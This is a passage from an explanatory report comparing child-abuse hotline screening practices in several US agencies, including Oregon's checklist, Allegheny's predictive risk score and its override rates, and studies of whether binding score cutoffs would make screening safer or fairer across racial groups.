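- The abuse is in the past, and the alleged abuser has since died of unrelated causes.
- The child is not an Oregon child.
- The alleged abuser is a child who lives in another jurisdiction.
- The abuse happened in another country, and the alleged abuser is there.

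A report with no ticked allegation may be assigned if a tribe, the police or the state office that investigates abuse in care settings asks for it and a supervisor agrees. If a report contains neither an allegation nor any sign of risk to a child, the screener deletes it.

None of these reasons allows a screener to close a report because the family seems to be coping, or to assign one because something feels wrong. On paper, Oregon's checklist is stricter about overrides than Allegheny's algorithm, because an Allegheny supervisor can set aside a preset decision for any reason they can justify in writing.

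Screeners exercise much of their discretion in deciding which allegations to tick. For the hungry boy, the most relevant allegation is failure to provide for a child's basic needs. According to the manual, a lack of food at home is not neglect in itself, so the screener should ask how often it happens, how long it has lasted and whether the child eats elsewhere, such as at school or with relatives. Dirty clothes count only if they repeatedly and severely affect the child's daily activities, or are likely to cause or worsen an injury or illness.

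One screener could decide that two weeks of hunger meet this definition and tick the box. Another could learn that the boy eats a full lunch at school and that an aunt has started cooking, and leave it blank. Each would get the recommendation that matched their reading, and neither would need an override. The checklist makes the decision easier to explain and review, because a supervisor can compare the ticked box with its definition, but two screeners may still read that definition differently.

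The family's four earlier reports matter less than they would in a predictive model. The screener must review them, and they could help show that the boy's hunger is part of chronic neglect, a lasting pattern of unmet needs that the manual recognises. But a long history is not an allegation and cannot by itself produce a recommendation to assign the report.

Under Oregon's administrative rules, a screener who is about to close a fourth consecutive report on the same child or household must assign it instead if a child under five lives in the home. Only the hotline's program manager, or someone acting for the manager, can approve an exception. The rule sets a cutoff based on the number of reports, and in that respect it is firmer than anything the algorithm imposed. It would not apply to the boy's family, because he is nine and his sister is fourteen. The manual's list of overrides omits the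 rule, so it isn't clear how a screener records such a decision on the checklist.

For assigned reports, the checklist also sets how quickly an investigator must respond. The screener first checks for six situations that allow a response within 10 business days, such as the death of the alleged abuser. If none applies, the screener checks for eight signs of urgency, including a current injury and a family that may be about to leave. If any sign is present, the investigator must respond within 24 hours. Otherwise, the deadline is 72 hours.

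### What is known about the results since 2022

The hotline has tested whether staff using the checklist reach the same answers. In April and October 2023, it gave written case descriptions to about 180 people, including screeners, supervisors and managers. The researchers split them at random into three groups, gave each group seven cases, and aimed for at least 80 percent of staff to make the correct decision (Oregon Child Abuse Hotline annual report, 2023).

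Staff correctly decided whether to assign or close a report 85 percent of the time in April and 81 percent in October. They were less accurate on urgency. They correctly chose a 24-hour response 79 percent of the time in April and 76 percent in October, and a 72-hour response 59 percent of the time in both rounds.

Staff recognised sexual abuse every time it was present, but neglect 83 percent of the time, a threat of harm 67 percent and mental injury only 40 percent. Missing one allegation does not always change the outcome, because a ticked box for another allegation will still lead to an investigation.

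These are respectable results for the main decision, but they don't show that the checklist made screening more consistent, because the hotline has published no comparable test from the years when screeners used the algorithm or from before then. The test was also easier than a real call, because everyone read the same facts. On the phone, two screeners may ask different questions and get different facts.

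Reviews of real reports give higher figures. According to the last annual report from the Oregon Child Abuse Hotline (2024), reviewers found the decision to assign or close correct in 95 percent of cases in 2023 and 96 percent in 2024, when they examined 1,568 reports. They counted a decision as correct if it followed the state's rules and procedures, so these figures don't show whether the children in closed reports turned out to be safe. The reviewers found that screeners had documented enough information in only 69 percent of the reports, which limits how well anyone could check the decisions.

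The share of reports that screeners assign may have fallen slightly. It was 51 percent in 2018 and between 47 and 50 percent in every month of 2023. The hotline links this decrease to the checklist. The share was 48 percent in 2024. In 2025, screeners assigned 47,298 of 97,058 reports, or 49 percent, according to figures Oregon DHS presented to legislators.

A change of two or three percentage points is weak evidence of an effect. The rate was 43 percent in 2012, long before either tool, and hotline staff have noticed that it tends to fall when calls increase. The number of investigations has not fallen, because the hotline now documents more reports than the state did in 2018.

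Staff and outside partners have asked for changes to the checklist. In spring 2024 the hotline set up six groups to work through their suggestions. Members included doctors, school representatives, tribal staff and people who had been through the child welfare system. The hotline expected to introduce a revised version in early 2026.

Reducing racial disparity is still one of the hotline's four stated goals for the checklist. The hotline expects that applying the same definitions to everyone will make decisions fairer, but its annual reports for 2023 and 2024 don't give investigation rates by race. The closest measure they include is how often screeners gathered enough information about a family's culture. Reviewers judged that screeners did so in 61 percent of cases in 2023 and 43 percent in 2024, against a target of 80 percent.

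## How often staff disagree with the score, and why

Staff can depart from a score in three ways. They can decide without looking at it. They can look at it and decide otherwise, as a Douglas County team does when it closes a report despite a score of 19. Or they can override a default decision, which is possible only in Allegheny County among these four agencies. Oregon's screeners had to tick a box confirming that they had reviewed the scores, but the box did not record whether the scores had influenced them.

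The agencies' records capture some of these acts better than others.

| Agency | Deciding without looking | Looking and deciding otherwise | Overriding a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Ruled out for scored reports, because staff must run the tool before finalising a decision | Researchers can compare scores with decisions | Visible as a change to the preset decision |
| Douglas | Visible in the researchers' recordings of meetings | Visible in the recordings, which captured teams' reactions to the score | No defaults |
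| Larimer | Partly visible: notes give the score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one | Researchers can compare scores with decisions | No defaults |
| Oregon | A ticked box shows only that the screener claimed to have looked | The published steps had no place to explain it | No defaults |

Even in Allegheny, override counts miss much of the disagreement. They include cases where a supervisor closes a report with a mandatory label, but not those where a screener sees a score of 17 and recommends closing the report. Without a cutoff, it is also unclear what would count as disagreement, because teams have no rule for what to do with a score of 12.

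### Allegheny's override rate

According to Allegheny County DHS, staff screened in 61 percent of the reports that the tool marked for automatic screen-in between 1 December 2016 and 29 November 2018. Supervisors overrode the default for the other 39 percent or so. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) found a lower rate in logs from the tool's first year, when supervisors overrode nearly one in four.

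The first-year logs include the tool's first four months, when its scoring rule was narrower, but the county's figure leaves them out. Until the end of November 2016, the tool produced a score only if the county already had a record of a child named in the report. From December, a record of any adult was enough, so the tool began scoring many babies whose parents had a history.

What each figure counts probably matters more. Chouldechova and colleagues don't say which reports their "one in four" is a share of. Their chart of decisions covers all 11,157 reports since the launch, including those about families with an open case, which left staff nothing to decide. Such a report can carry the mandatory label without anyone following or overriding it.

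Later studies left such reports out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) excluded the 19 percent of scored reports that the law required the county to investigate, then the 19 percent of the remainder that concerned open investigations. That leaves about 66 of every 100 reports. If supervisors had overridden 25 of the 100, all of them among those 66, their override rate on the 66 would be 38 percent, almost exactly the county's figure. The match may be partly luck, because reports with the mandatory label may be a different mix from the rest.

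Two studies looked only at reports where staff had a choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in 66 percent of those displayed as mandatory. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that staff screened in 63 percent of 1,494 such reports.

| Source | Period | Screened in despite the option to override |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | First year from August 2016 | About 75%, of an unstated total |
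| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | 66% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | 63% |
| Allegheny County DHS | December 2016 to November 2018 | 61% |

Supervisors probably closed between 34 and 39 percent of the mandatory reports they were free to close. The rate may have risen slightly over time, but the differences are small, the periods overlap and the exclusions vary. There is no sign that staff became more likely to follow the score as they gained experience with it.

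Some supervisors overrode the label much more often than others, and Chouldechova and colleagues found the overrides of the highest-risk reports difficult to explain. They suggest that the county had not properly integrated the tool into how it handled calls from a new state hotline. They add that the model may have become less accurate since its launch, which would justify some of the overrides.

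Before running the tool, an Allegheny screener rates the child's risk and the immediate danger, each from 1 to 3, and multiplying the two ratings gives a number from 1 to 9. In the logs, final decisions followed this number much more closely than they followed the tool's score, and the number and the score had no clear relationship. Screeners seem to have judged the allegation, which the first version of the model did not use, and then largely kept to that judgment. Staff screened in more than a quarter of reports at every score, even the lowest.

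All of these override rates are for the original "mandatory" rule. Allegheny County DHS gave no rate for the current protocols in its April 2024 summary. The best indication that agreement with the score has grown comes from Cheng and Chouldechova, who also studied reports about Black and white children from February to December 2019. Among otherwise similar reports in that period, each extra point of score was associated with a 1.9 percentage point higher chance of being screened in, up from 0.6 percentage points between December 2016 and July 2018.

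That is a large change, but several things had happened around the same time. The county had introduced a new model and new defaults in November 2018, and in February 2019 it fixed a fault that had been displaying wrong scores since the launch.

### When the screen displayed the wrong score

The fault was in the tool's live searches of the county's databases, which sometimes returned a zero for something that was on file. If the searches had missed the hungry boy's four earlier reports, the screen might have shown a 12 instead of a 19. The screener would not have known about the fault, but could still have opened the family's file and counted the reports.

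De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident to study whether staff follow a score when it is wrong. They recalculated the scores with the right data and compared both versions with staff decisions up to December 2017. Most displayed scores were correct or close to it. Where the two versions differed, decisions tracked the correct score more closely than the displayed one.

The difference was clearest when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators, who did not see the scores, then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in the same range. The extra investigations therefore do not seem to have come from caution alone.

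Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. When the screen wrongly labelled a report mandatory, they still screened it in 57 percent of the time, not far below the 66 percent for all reports with the label. Cheng and Chouldechova found the same imbalance with a longer run of data. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if its displayed score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high. They may notice a troubling history that the score has missed more easily than they notice that a high score is unjustified. They may also worry more about missing a child in danger.

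None of this proves that anyone noticed a mistake. The correct score summarises the family's file, so a screener who read the file and ignored the displayed score would also make decisions that tracked the correct score. De-Arteaga and colleagues reply that the tool clearly changed behaviour. Among reports whose correct score met the cutoff, the share screened in rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 percent.

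But within that high-risk group, staff screened in roughly the same share of reports whatever score the screen displayed, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score therefore probably did not cause the whole rise. The training and new routine may have made staff take family history more seriously in general, which would be a benefit of the tool separate from any effect of following its score.

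In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a follow-up with the same main title as their earlier paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used a regression that accounted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They found that staff were slightly too ready to follow the mandatory label, which meant that closing a report required a supervisor's approval. Reports that wrongly displayed the label had roughly double the odds of being screened in. Once investigated, they had only about a quarter of the usual odds of leading to services or a reopened case. Both estimates are imprecise and miss the researchers' chosen 1 percent significance level, but together they suggest that the mistaken default sent investigators to some families unnecessarily.

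The fault was also a rather easy test of whether staff can catch wrong scores. A false zero can lower a score only by hiding something that is on file, and staff had access to the file. They would be much less likely to catch a score based on an error in the file itself, such as an old allegation that was never true. And the fault did not occur at random, so the reports with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected decisions.

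### Experience with and without the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues attributed part of the result to the screeners' experience making decisions before the score existed. They wondered whether screeners hired later would do as well.

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior because each had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. They classed 16 as junior because each had started after the launch and handled at least 300. Another 49 people, mostly temporary staff, handled about a quarter of the reports.

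Senior screeners screened in more reports than junior ones at the same score. Adjusted for the allegations, the family and the supervisor, the gap was about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and 4 percentage points at a score of 20. The gap narrowed because junior screeners followed the score more closely. Each extra point of score raised the chance of a screen-in by 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones.

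This fits the idea that people who learned the job with the tool rely on it a little more. Or supervisors may give the harder reports to experienced staff, as some told the researchers they sometimes do. The two groups' reports had nearly identical average scores, but a report can be difficult in ways that neither the score nor the adjustments capture. The study also had no good measure of which children had actually been maltreated, so it can't show whether the senior screeners had better judgment or were just more inclined to investigate.

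Junior screeners responded to scores that were too low about as strongly as senior screeners did, which is fairly reassuring given the worry about new staff. But that result covers only the tool's first two years, when new staff sat beside colleagues who remembered working without it. Ten years after the launch, few such colleagues probably remain.

### What screeners told researchers

Decision records show when staff departed from a score but seldom why. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited Allegheny's call-screening office twice within two weeks to find out. They spent about 37.5 hours watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Many of the staff were still uneasy about the tool, which had been in use for about five years.

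Staff had information about a family that the model did not have. They used the details of the allegation to form an explanation of what was happening in the home, then judged whether the score fitted it. According to Allegheny County DHS's summary, a Colorado study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues similarly found that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from elsewhere.

Some of the disagreement was about whether a call warranted investigation, not about the family's risk. A screener can accept that a teenager with a long history is quite likely to enter foster care within two years and still see no reason to investigate a call about missed homework. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that staff may trust the tool's measurement but think something else matters more in the case in front of them.

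According to the county's summary of the interviews, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations, and some were reluctant to take on the extra work of disagreeing. Both reactions can lead staff to follow recommendations they disagree with. If a third or more of the mandatory reports still ended in an override, the true rate of disagreement was presumably higher.

Despite their training, the screeners also knew very little about how the tool worked, and some of their guesses about it were wrong. Some reran it with slightly different entries to see what would change the score, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. The screeners felt the county gave little weight to their feedback, which further reduced their trust.

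Not knowing what the model includes makes it harder for screeners to override the score well. A screener who doesn't know whether the score already reflects a father's time in jail can't tell whether to consider that fact in addition to the score. The override log would look the same whether screeners overrode the score because the caller described something the model didn't have or because they guessed wrongly about what it includes.

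Thirteen people in one office are too few to show how common these views were, and people may describe their work differently with a researcher beside them. But the interviews help explain why the override rate varied so much between supervisors, since each had to work out for themselves what the score meant.

The county draws a more favourable conclusion from the same research. It calls the staff's use of the tool prudent and contrasts their scepticism with the large literature on biases in human judgment, which is a fair reminder that overrides can be mistakes. But Fogliato and colleagues found that racial gaps were smaller in the decisions staff made with the tool than they would have been under the model alone.

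### An advisory score in a western county

When a score is purely advisory, there are no overrides to count, so researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it. Haim and Vaithianathan did this in their unnamed western county, which reviews reports in RED teams much as Colorado's counties do. Each team has a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who have an hour to review up to four reports. From 16 December 2021, the supervisor could open a score from 1 to 20, shown with a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". The county told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information.

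Only the morning teams could see the score. Teams logged using it for 4,424 of the 12,243 post-launch records analysed. Morning meetings produced 5,864 of those records, so if all the logged uses came from morning meetings, teams used the score about three-quarters of the time when they could see it, close to the rate in Larimer.

The effects were small and concentrated in low-risk reports. In the fullest version of the main analysis, children with low or medium scores were about 9 percentage points less likely to be screened in when the team used the score. More of the low-risk children whom teams screened in went to the less intrusive of the county's two investigation tracks.

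These numbers are weaker evidence than the study's size suggests, because the main analysis uses only 6,845 of the roughly 130,000 records and compares teams that chose to use the score with teams that chose not to. An appendix avoids this self-selection by comparing reports by whether the score was available. When it was available, teams screened in about 4 percentage points fewer low-risk children and 5 points more high-risk ones. That would be closer to what the county wanted, but it is hard to reconcile with the study's main finding of no effect on higher-risk reports.

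The deeper weakness is that nobody knows how the morning and afternoon teams differed before the launch. Afterwards, morning teams screened in 48 percent of their records and afternoon teams 37 percent. Taken alone, this would suggest that the score increased investigations. But morning teams may always have been readier to investigate, and the usual way to allow for that is to subtract the earlier gap from the later one:

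effect = (morning after − afternoon after) − (morning before − afternoon before)

The later gap is 11 points. If the earlier gap was 14 points, the score reduced screen-ins by 3 points, and if it was 8, the score increased them by 3. The earlier gap is unknown because the timestamps in the county's records were too unreliable to sort the earlier meetings into mornings and afternoons. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their design in the abstract as this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, but acknowledge as a limitation that they couldn't make it without the morning and afternoon labels. They adjusted instead for the supervisor, the date and the type of report, which helps but doesn't show how large the earlier gap was.

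In another test, which does not depend on the time of day, the researchers compared reports just below and just above each point where the display changes colour. Predicted risk is almost the same on either side. Crossing from orange to red raised the share of reports screened in and the share sent for a formal investigation. Most other boundaries made no clear difference, and crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced screen-ins. The result is modest, but it suggests that some teams treated red as a recommendation, although the county had never set a cutoff.

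The effects faded even though teams logged the score as used increasingly often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that supervisors may have learned from the score and begun to apply those lessons without it, or may have learned to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate as reporting changed after the pandemic. The tool would have done its job if supervisors had learned from it, but not if they had come to ignore it. A county cannot determine which of these explanations is correct from a log of how often teams open the score.

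## Whether firmer cutoffs would make screening safer or fairer

Allegheny's supervisors closed more than a third of the "mandatory" reports they were free to close, and Douglas teams rarely changed a decision because of a high score. An agency that trusted its model more than its staff could respond with a binding cutoff, a score at which staff must investigate, with no overrides. It could also require staff to close every report below a low score. None of the four agencies has done either.

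The argument for a binding screen-in has three premises:

1. Children with high scores are more likely than others to come to serious harm.
2. Staff who are free to choose close the reports on many of these children.
3. An investigation would protect at least some of the children whose reports staff now close.

If all three are true, requiring an investigation at high scores would protect children whom the agency now misses. The think tank FREOPP makes a related case for predictive models in general, arguing that earlier reports, police calls and emergency room visits may each look minor alone but quite different together. Similarly, if low-scoring children are seldom in danger and staff investigate many of them anyway, a binding screen-out would spare families a frightening visit and free investigators for other work.

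The case against firmer cutoffs is that staff have information the model lacks, for example that an aunt has moved in to cook for a boy who was reported to be going hungry. If staff mostly close high-scoring reports when they have such reassuring information, those children are safer than their scores suggest, and a compulsory visit would achieve little.

This objection is strongest in Colorado, where the models leave out the new allegation. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Grimon and Mills say that Larimer's agency deliberately kept the model's inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own diligence and expertise mattered. Oregon's screeners had less of an advantage because the models there did use the type of allegation, but the screeners still knew what the caller had described.

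### Whether the scores are right and the staff wrong

The first premise has good support. Among Larimer children whose teams had no access to scores, Grimon and Mills found that harm measured from hospital records rose steadily with the score, and the pattern was similar across racial, gender and income groups. But around the time of a report, low-scoring children went to emergency rooms about as often as high-scoring ones. A low score is therefore a poor guide to whether a child is in immediate danger. This is a bigger problem for a rule that requires low-scoring reports to be screened out than for one that requires high-scoring reports to be screened in.

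Staff close many high-scoring reports, and there is some evidence that they choose the wrong ones when they have no score. Among Larimer children who scored 16 to 20, teams that couldn't see the scores tended to investigate those with fewer recent hospital visits of a kind that can suggest maltreatment. The investigated children were 0.24 standard deviations lower on the harm index than the children whose reports the teams closed. That difference disappeared when teams could see the scores, although they still had no hospital records and could still ignore the scores.

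So a county may not need to bind its staff to a cutoff to get better choices among high-scoring children. Staff also seem to use the scores selectively. In the Douglas recordings, Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores, where no cutoff would fall.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because families who get a visit differ from families who don't. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) addresses this problem by comparing children just above Allegheny's existing threshold for a default investigation with children just below it. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, so any difference in their later outcomes probably comes from the extra investigations.

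Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the report, regardless of gender, race or age. The rise in preventive care makes it unlikely that parents were keeping injured children away from doctors. The researchers attribute the improvement to the investigation itself, not to removals or to parents' contact with the criminal justice system. But investigations also made parents more likely to go to jail, which injury counts don't measure.

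This is good evidence for having a default but weaker evidence for making it binding. The comparison measures the effect of a visit on families who are investigated only because of the default. A binding rule would add the families whose reports supervisors now close despite the default. If the supervisors' reasons are sound, those families have less to gain from a visit. Two months is also a short time to judge the effect on a child.

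### A binding rule applied to Oregon's records

Oregon's historical records show roughly how many decisions a binding rule would change. Oregon DHS tested the model on 144,166 children and published what screeners had decided about them and how many the state removed within two years.

About 3 percent of the children, or 4,325, would have scored 4 for removal. Screeners had assigned 67 percent of them for investigation and closed the reports on the other 33 percent. Of the children in those closed reports, the state later removed 40 percent. The effect of a rule that required screeners to assign every 4 follows from these figures:

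- Extra children investigated: 144,166 × 0.03 × 0.33 ≈ 1,430
- Later removed: 1,430 × 0.40 ≈ 570
- Not removed within two years: 1,430 × 0.60 ≈ 860

Three in five of the extra investigations would have concerned children whom the state did not go on to remove.

At the other end, 15 percent of the children, or 21,625, would have scored 1. Screeners had assigned 34 percent of them, about 7,350, for investigation, and the state later removed about 1 percent of those. A rule that required screeners to close every case with a score of 1 would have prevented all of these investigations, including those of about 70 children who were later removed.

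| Binding rule | Children whose decision changes | Later removed | Not later removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every 4 | 1,430 more investigated | 570 | 860 |
| Investigate every 3 and 4 | 15,050 more investigated | 2,070 | 12,980 |
| Close every 1 | 7,350 fewer investigated | 70 | 7,280 |

The middle row shows the effect of lowering the cutoff. Screeners had closed reports on about 3,060 children whom the state later removed. A cutoff of 4 would have led to investigations for fewer than a fifth of these children, and a cutoff of 3 for about two-thirds. But the cutoff of 3 would have added more than ten times as many investigations as the cutoff of 4, and six in seven of those added would have involved children who stayed at home.

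These counts are approximate because the department published whole percentages. "3 percent" could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5, so a cutoff of 4 would have added between about 1,170 and 1,690 investigations. The counts also treat each child separately. A rule based on each report's highest score would also have led to investigations of lower-scoring siblings, and would have closed fewer of the reports involving a child who scored 1.

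Together, the rules for 4s and 1s would have cut the number of children investigated by about 9 percent while reaching 570 children whom screeners had missed. The department saw the gap between predictions and decisions at the low end of the scale as the tool's main opportunity, but it did not propose a binding rule. It wrote that predictions "should never be the sole driving force behind critical decisions" and that experts would sometimes reach a different conclusion about risk.

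The law would also have been an obstacle, because reports about some of the 1,430 children probably described nothing that Oregon counts as abuse, and reports about some of the 7,350 probably did describe abuse.

Neither count shows how much harm a rule would have prevented. For any one child, the benefit of an investigation is a difference:

benefit = harm if the agency closes the report − harm if it investigates

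The records contain only one of these two quantities for each child. For the 570 children, they show that a removal followed a closed report, but not that a visit would have changed anything. The trouble may have started months later, or a visit might only have led to the same removal sooner. The 860 others were not necessarily safe either. Some may have suffered harm that nobody reported, and a visit might have helped them.

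The 7,350 low-scoring children had already been investigated, and those visits may partly explain why so few of them entered care. Among children who scored 1 and whose reports screeners closed, the removal rate was even lower, at 0.4 percent. That suggests the visits prevented few removals, although screeners had presumably closed the safer reports.

Oregon's table also gives the opposing case some support. Among children who scored 4, the state removed 62 percent of those whose reports screeners had assigned and 40 percent of those whose reports they had closed. Screeners may have recognised some of the safer families, but part of the difference would appear even if they had chosen at random, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal. The children whose reports screeners closed were still not low risk, since their 40 percent chance of removal was almost six times the average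 for all the children in the table.

### Simulated cutoffs in Larimer

Unlike Oregon, Grimon and Mills had a measure of harm that did not depend on the agency's own decisions, because they used hospital records. State law prevented them from running a trial with decisions made by the model alone, so they used the records to simulate one. The hospital results in their 2026 revision cover all 4,681 children in the trial and show a 21 percent fall in injuries, compared with 29 percent in the earlier version.

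Their first simulation hands every decision to the model. It starts with the children whose teams had no scores and supposes that the county had investigated the 30 percent with the highest predicted risk, the same share that teams investigated in reality. Where the model and the team agree, the child's actual outcome stands. Where the team investigated but the model would not have, the researchers assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the model. The remaining children are those the team turned away but the model would have investigated. For them, the researchers subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that actually occurred:

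simulated harm = max(y − R, H)

Here y is the child's actual value on the harm index, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H is the index's lowest possible value, which a child with none of the relevant hospital visits would have. Nobody knows R, so the researchers tried a range of values for it.

Staff with access to the score did better than the model alone for any R below one standard deviation, and about as well for larger values. One standard deviation would be a very large benefit, twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and children who didn't. But the difference between staff and model was not statistically significant, so the claim in the paper's abstract that humans and algorithms together "would outperform algorithmic automation" is stronger than this result supports. However, the model did no better than staff even though the assumptions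 favoured it.

The researchers also considered a hypothetical agency that could predict harm perfectly and investigated the 30 percent of children who would later suffer the most. Even that agency would do better than Larimer's teams only if each visit reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, because predicting harm is of limited use if visits do little to prevent it.

The second simulation, which is closer to what a county might adopt, tests whether teams should have investigated a few more of the highest-scoring children, as they would under a mandatory cutoff. When teams could not see the score, children scoring 20 whose reports they closed had later harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, so a cutoff might well have helped them. When teams could see the score, later harm in this group was only about 0.1 standard deviations above the average. The teams investigated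 no more of the children scoring 20 than before, but they seem to have chosen better among them. Grimon and Mills conclude that letting staff see the score had already achieved much of what a cutoff could, without the extra investigations.

That conclusion rests on a small group, the closed reports at a single score. The estimated fall in harm is 0.46 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.07, which implies a 95 percent interval from a fall of nearly one standard deviation to no fall. Failing to find a significant further benefit from a cutoff is therefore weak evidence that there would be none. Also, the average level of harm among reported children is not safe, and some children at that level might still benefit from a visit.

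No randomised trial appears to have tested a binding cutoff. In the Northampton County trial by Baron and colleagues, supervisors also kept their discretion.

### Racial gaps when the model decides alone

Following the scores alone would have widened the racial gap in Allegheny's screening decisions, according to a 2022 Carnegie Mellon University study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues. (This is a different Cheng from the one who compared senior and junior screeners.) The screen-in rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children, compared with 9 points higher in the decisions staff made with the tool. This casts doubt on some supporters' hope that firmer rules would also be fairer because they treat every family with the same score alike. In interviews, screeners described weighing a family's whole situation and correcting for what they saw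 as the model's limits.

County officials told the Associated Press that the research was "hypothetical" and that staff could always override the tool. In a later study, two of the tool's developers likewise call the comparison purely theoretical because nobody designed the tool to work without human supervision. This is a fair defence of the tool as used, but a binding cutoff would remove the override that the defence depends on and bring the county closer to the hypothetical case.

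The Larimer simulations had similar results. Grimon and Mills estimate that under the model alone, the county would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the score, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children. Gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and income were smaller when teams could see the score than under the model alone, though several of these estimates are imprecise.

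### Racial gaps before and after Allegheny's launch

A different comparison is more favourable to the tool. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) asked whether the racial gap in staff decisions changed once staff had the score. They studied 79,725 GPS reports from January 2010 to September 2019, about half of which involved a Black child.

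Before the launch, staff screened in reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. Afterwards, the gap was 7.6 points. Among reports with the same score and similar circumstances, it roughly halved, from 6.4 points to 3.3. It narrowed most at scores of 18 to 20, from 9.2 points to 3.2. Most reports with these scores fall under the county's default screen-in, and the researchers credit the default with much of the improvement.

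The gap in removals within three months also shrank by 1.7 points, or about half. The researchers estimated this using CPS reports, which the county must always investigate, as a comparison group, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

A smaller gap is not an improvement if the original gap reflected real differences in danger, so the researchers also compared Black and white children who were equally likely to enter foster care within six months if left at home. They could estimate the gap between these groups only as a range, which was 8.8 to 10.4 percent before the launch and 6.2 to 7.2 percent after it.

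The gap seems to have narrowed partly because staff investigated more high-risk white families. Missed removals, the share of reports that staff closed but that ended in a removal within six months, fell by 22 percent for white families and 11 percent for Black families. These figures do not show that staff investigated fewer Black families. The fall in missed removals is also partly automatic, because a high-risk report that a default moves into investigation no longer counts as missed, even if the child fares no better.

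One drawback was that, at scores of 18 to 20, more investigations ended without a removal than before the launch. The researchers think the benefits outweighed this because a visit can lead to help at home, and because the share of reports that led to an investigation confirming no allegation fell at every level of risk. That judgement is plausible, but it depends on how much harm an unnecessary investigation does, which the study doesn't measure.

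In the yearly figures, the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened in later years, though it stayed narrower among the highest scores. The 2016 figure includes seven months before the tool existed. The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In a 2023 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues put the fall in the overall gap at 2.0 points instead of 3.3. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county.

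Fogliato and colleagues studied the same tool and found that its launch had not changed racial gaps. The two findings do conflict, since both studies compare decisions before and after the launch. Different years and statistical adjustments may explain the conflict, particularly if the gap kept changing after 2016.

The county also commissioned two evaluations from Stanford. The first, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), found no significant change in how consistently screeners handled reports about different racial groups, but it probably included too few reports to detect one. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the gains in accuracy it found were clearest for white children.

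The second evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, is more relevant to firmer rules because it covers the period after the county strengthened its defaults. They compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the county used any tool, with about 20,000 reported between late October 2019 and March 2021. The chance of a screen-in rose by about 2 percentage points, and reports under the high-risk protocol accounted for nearly all of the increase. Racial differences in screening and in the services that followed generally narrowed, while some racial differences in outcomes over the next 180 days narrowed and others widened.

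Removals within 180 days of a screen-in fell by 2.7 percentage points. They also fell by 1.5 points after CPS reports, which the tool does not affect, so the tool can't account for the whole decline. Investigated families were 8 points less likely to be accepted for services, even though their average risk score had risen. A policy that sends investigators to riskier families but leads to fewer services may not be protecting children as its supporters expect. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or the pandemic.

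### How the findings fit together

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of staff using the tool with those of the model alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with staff decisions from before the tool was introduced. Both findings can be right, because a model can produce a wide racial gap on its own and still narrow the gap in staff decisions.

In an invented example, a county receives 100 reports about Black families and 100 about white families, and 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white families have high scores. Without the tool, staff investigate 80 percent of the high-scoring Black families, 60 percent of the high-scoring white families and 40 percent of everyone else.

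| Rule | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| Default at high scores, which staff follow 90 percent of the time for both groups | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Binding screen-in at high scores, with staff free elsewhere | 64 | 52 | 12 |
| Model alone: investigate all high scores and nobody else | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The default narrows the gap in investigations between Black and white families because it makes staff treat high-scoring families alike. Making the default binding widens the gap again, because it adds investigations in a group with twice as many Black families as white ones. The gap is widest when scores alone decide who is investigated, because any racial difference in scores then carries over fully into investigations.

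With different numbers, a binding screen-in could narrow the gap between Black and white families further, particularly if supervisors overrode the default more often for white families. A firmer rule's effect on fairness therefore depends on which families receive overrides and how scores differ between groups. A county could check both in its own records before changing the rule.

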